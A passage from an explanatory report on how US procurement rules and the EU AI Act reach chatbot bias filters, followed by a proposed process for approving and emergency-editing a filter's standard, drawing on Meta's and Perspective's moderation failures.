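The word also appears in an order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and are ideologically neutral. It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology, and includes "transgenderism", "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among that ideology's concepts.

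The effect on a particular filter is hard to predict. The order also counts discrimination by race or sex as part of that ideology, so giving men and women the same career advice seems safe, but a filter that made a chatbot call every surgeon "her" could count as manipulating "sexual representation". However, developers may include ideological judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can also meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Poibeau's remedy is therefore a way to comply with the order, even though Poibeau rejects its assumption that neutrality is possible.

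The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, which issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on December 11, 2025. Agencies must request from a vendor an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. None of these has to describe a bias filter. Agencies may choose to ask which outputs the filters restrict, how the vendor tested for bias, and whether a reseller has added its own classifiers. They should also consider asking for new disclosures when a vendor adds features. A vendor could therefore change a filter's standard without telling the agency, unless the contract requires notice.

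Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and a Department of Energy (2026) acquisition letter passes the requirements on to its contracting staff. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance expires two years after it was issued unless the Office's director extends it.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with bias more directly. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take steps against them. For systems that keep learning in service, Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs become the input for later operations, which the Act calls a feedback loop. Under Article 72,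 providers must also collect and analyse data on a system's performance after release.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The table shows the scope of each set of rules.

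| Rule | When it reaches a chatbot's bias filter | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US order and guidance | A federal agency buys the chatbot | Chatbots for the public, and national security systems |
| EU duty to examine data for bias | The filter is part of a high-risk system | Most general chatbots and forum filters |
| EU duty on feedback loops | The high-risk system also keeps learning in service | Fixed filters |
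| EU duty to monitor after release | The filter is part of a high-risk system | Most general chatbots and forum filters |

A chatbot that gives career advice would normally fall outside the three EU duties, while one that ranks applicants for an employer would fall within at least two of them. For the ranking chatbot, the Act requires the provider to search for bias but lets it set much of the standard, within the limits of discrimination law. The Act does not specify, for example, whether "a homosexual" is acceptable.

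### A process for approving changes

Because the law leaves operators so much discretion, they need their own procedure for setting the standard and approving changes. The problems at Meta and with Perspective suggest most of what that procedure should include.

1. One named person owns the standard and approves or rejects each change. Others can advise, but users should know who decided.
2. The owner writes down the new rule with its start date, languages and uses. The rule should state whether it covers old texts, as Meta's revised policies do. The labelling guide also has to match it. Perspective's public definition covered comments that were rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that its annotators could label a comment toxic if only one of the two was true.
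3. The owner records the reasons, including how much weight each group's views received and who disagreed.
4. Affected groups comment before the text is final. The operator should ask them which terms to remove as well as which to add, because an old ban can catch reclaimed words. The Board found that Meta had wrongly deleted a drag artist's video for using such a term about themselves.
5. Testers compare errors before and after the change for each group, region and language. An overall score can hide a failure like Perspective's, which gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.
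6. The operator publishes the change in every language the service supports. After a revision in December 2023, Meta enforced its new policy worldwide for many months while only the US English version was up to date.
7. People can appeal, and they find out whether anybody reviewed their case. Meta did not tell the users who reported the Polish and German posts that it had not prioritised their reports for review.
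8. The operator decides beforehand which test results would bring back the old version.

The British developer's public entry could be two lines long: "From June 1, we flag 'homosexual' as a noun for a person in English posts, except in quotations and discussions of the word. Most gay readers we consulted objected to this use, but some did not. We will review the rule in December." She would keep the fuller record and the test results with the filter's version number.

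Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a successor to Perspective. They wrote the requirements for a shared research tool, so an operator's process meets only some of them.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Does the process provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version behind every result | Yes |
| Validity | A clear statement of what the tool measures and where that stops | Yes, if the rule states its scope |
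| Contextuality | Speaker, target and earlier conversation as input | No, this depends on the filter's design |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how much people agree | No, though the reasons record disagreement |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests for each language | Yes |
| Independence | An open tool, separate from any vendor and from what it evaluates | No |
| Transparency | Open weights, training data and labelling rules | Only the rules |
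| Legitimacy | A definition made with affected communities that preserves disagreement | Yes, if consultation can change the rule |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published fixes | Partly, through appeals and the changelog |
| Sustainability | Funding that survives one funder's exit | No |

The most important gap is the lack of independence. If the developer also uses the chatbot's own filter to grade it, she will repeat the problem with Perspective. An outside panel of labellers would help even if she can't publish her weights.

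Some of the requirements also conflict with privacy. To treat a reclaimed slur correctly, a filter may need information that the speaker is gay, which many users would not want a company to store. Hartmann and colleagues accept that their proposals on context and transparency would increase the amount of personal data, and suggest that a tool report when context is missing. The developer could let users add context to an appeal instead of collecting it from everyone.

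The process for approving changes matters more as standards become easier to edit. Hartmann and colleagues point out that guard models that read a policy let whoever writes the prompt choose the definition, and that people track versions of prompts no more carefully than they did versions of models. They recommend following the example of contributors to an open-source evaluation tool from the research group EleutherAI, who raise a task's version number and record the date and reason whenever they make a change that affects its results.

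### Emergency edits

Some problems can't wait for consultation. Meta reviews its slur lists once a year, with extra reviews around elections and during crises, but it still reacted too slowly to the British riots in the summer of 2024. It designated the UK a high-risk location on August 6, after users had published all three posts that the Oversight Board later ordered it to remove. The operator therefore needs to decide in advance who can make an emergency edit, and on what evidence.

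Emergency edits should be limited to applying an existing rule to a new word or restoring the previous version after a faulty update, as xAI did with Grok's instructions. They should not change which groups the standard protects or what people may say about them. A new racist use of an emoji qualifies, but the rule on "a homosexual" does not, because the noun has been in use for decades and waiting a few more weeks will make little difference. Meta's January 2025 revision would not have qualified either, because it changed the rules themselves and no crisis required an answer within days.

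Temporary bans can also do harm, especially before an election. The Board's minority worried that removing a party's posts would keep voters from seeing what the party stands for. An emergency edit should therefore be as specific as possible. If an ordinary word suddenly becomes an insult, the filter could flag only the uses aimed at a person.

The owner can approve such an edit after a short test, but should publish it the same day with an expiry date. A fourteen-day limit would match the two-week offline update described earlier and leave time to collect labels and consult the people affected. If the owner has not confirmed the edit through the ordinary process by then, the filter returns to the previous standard.
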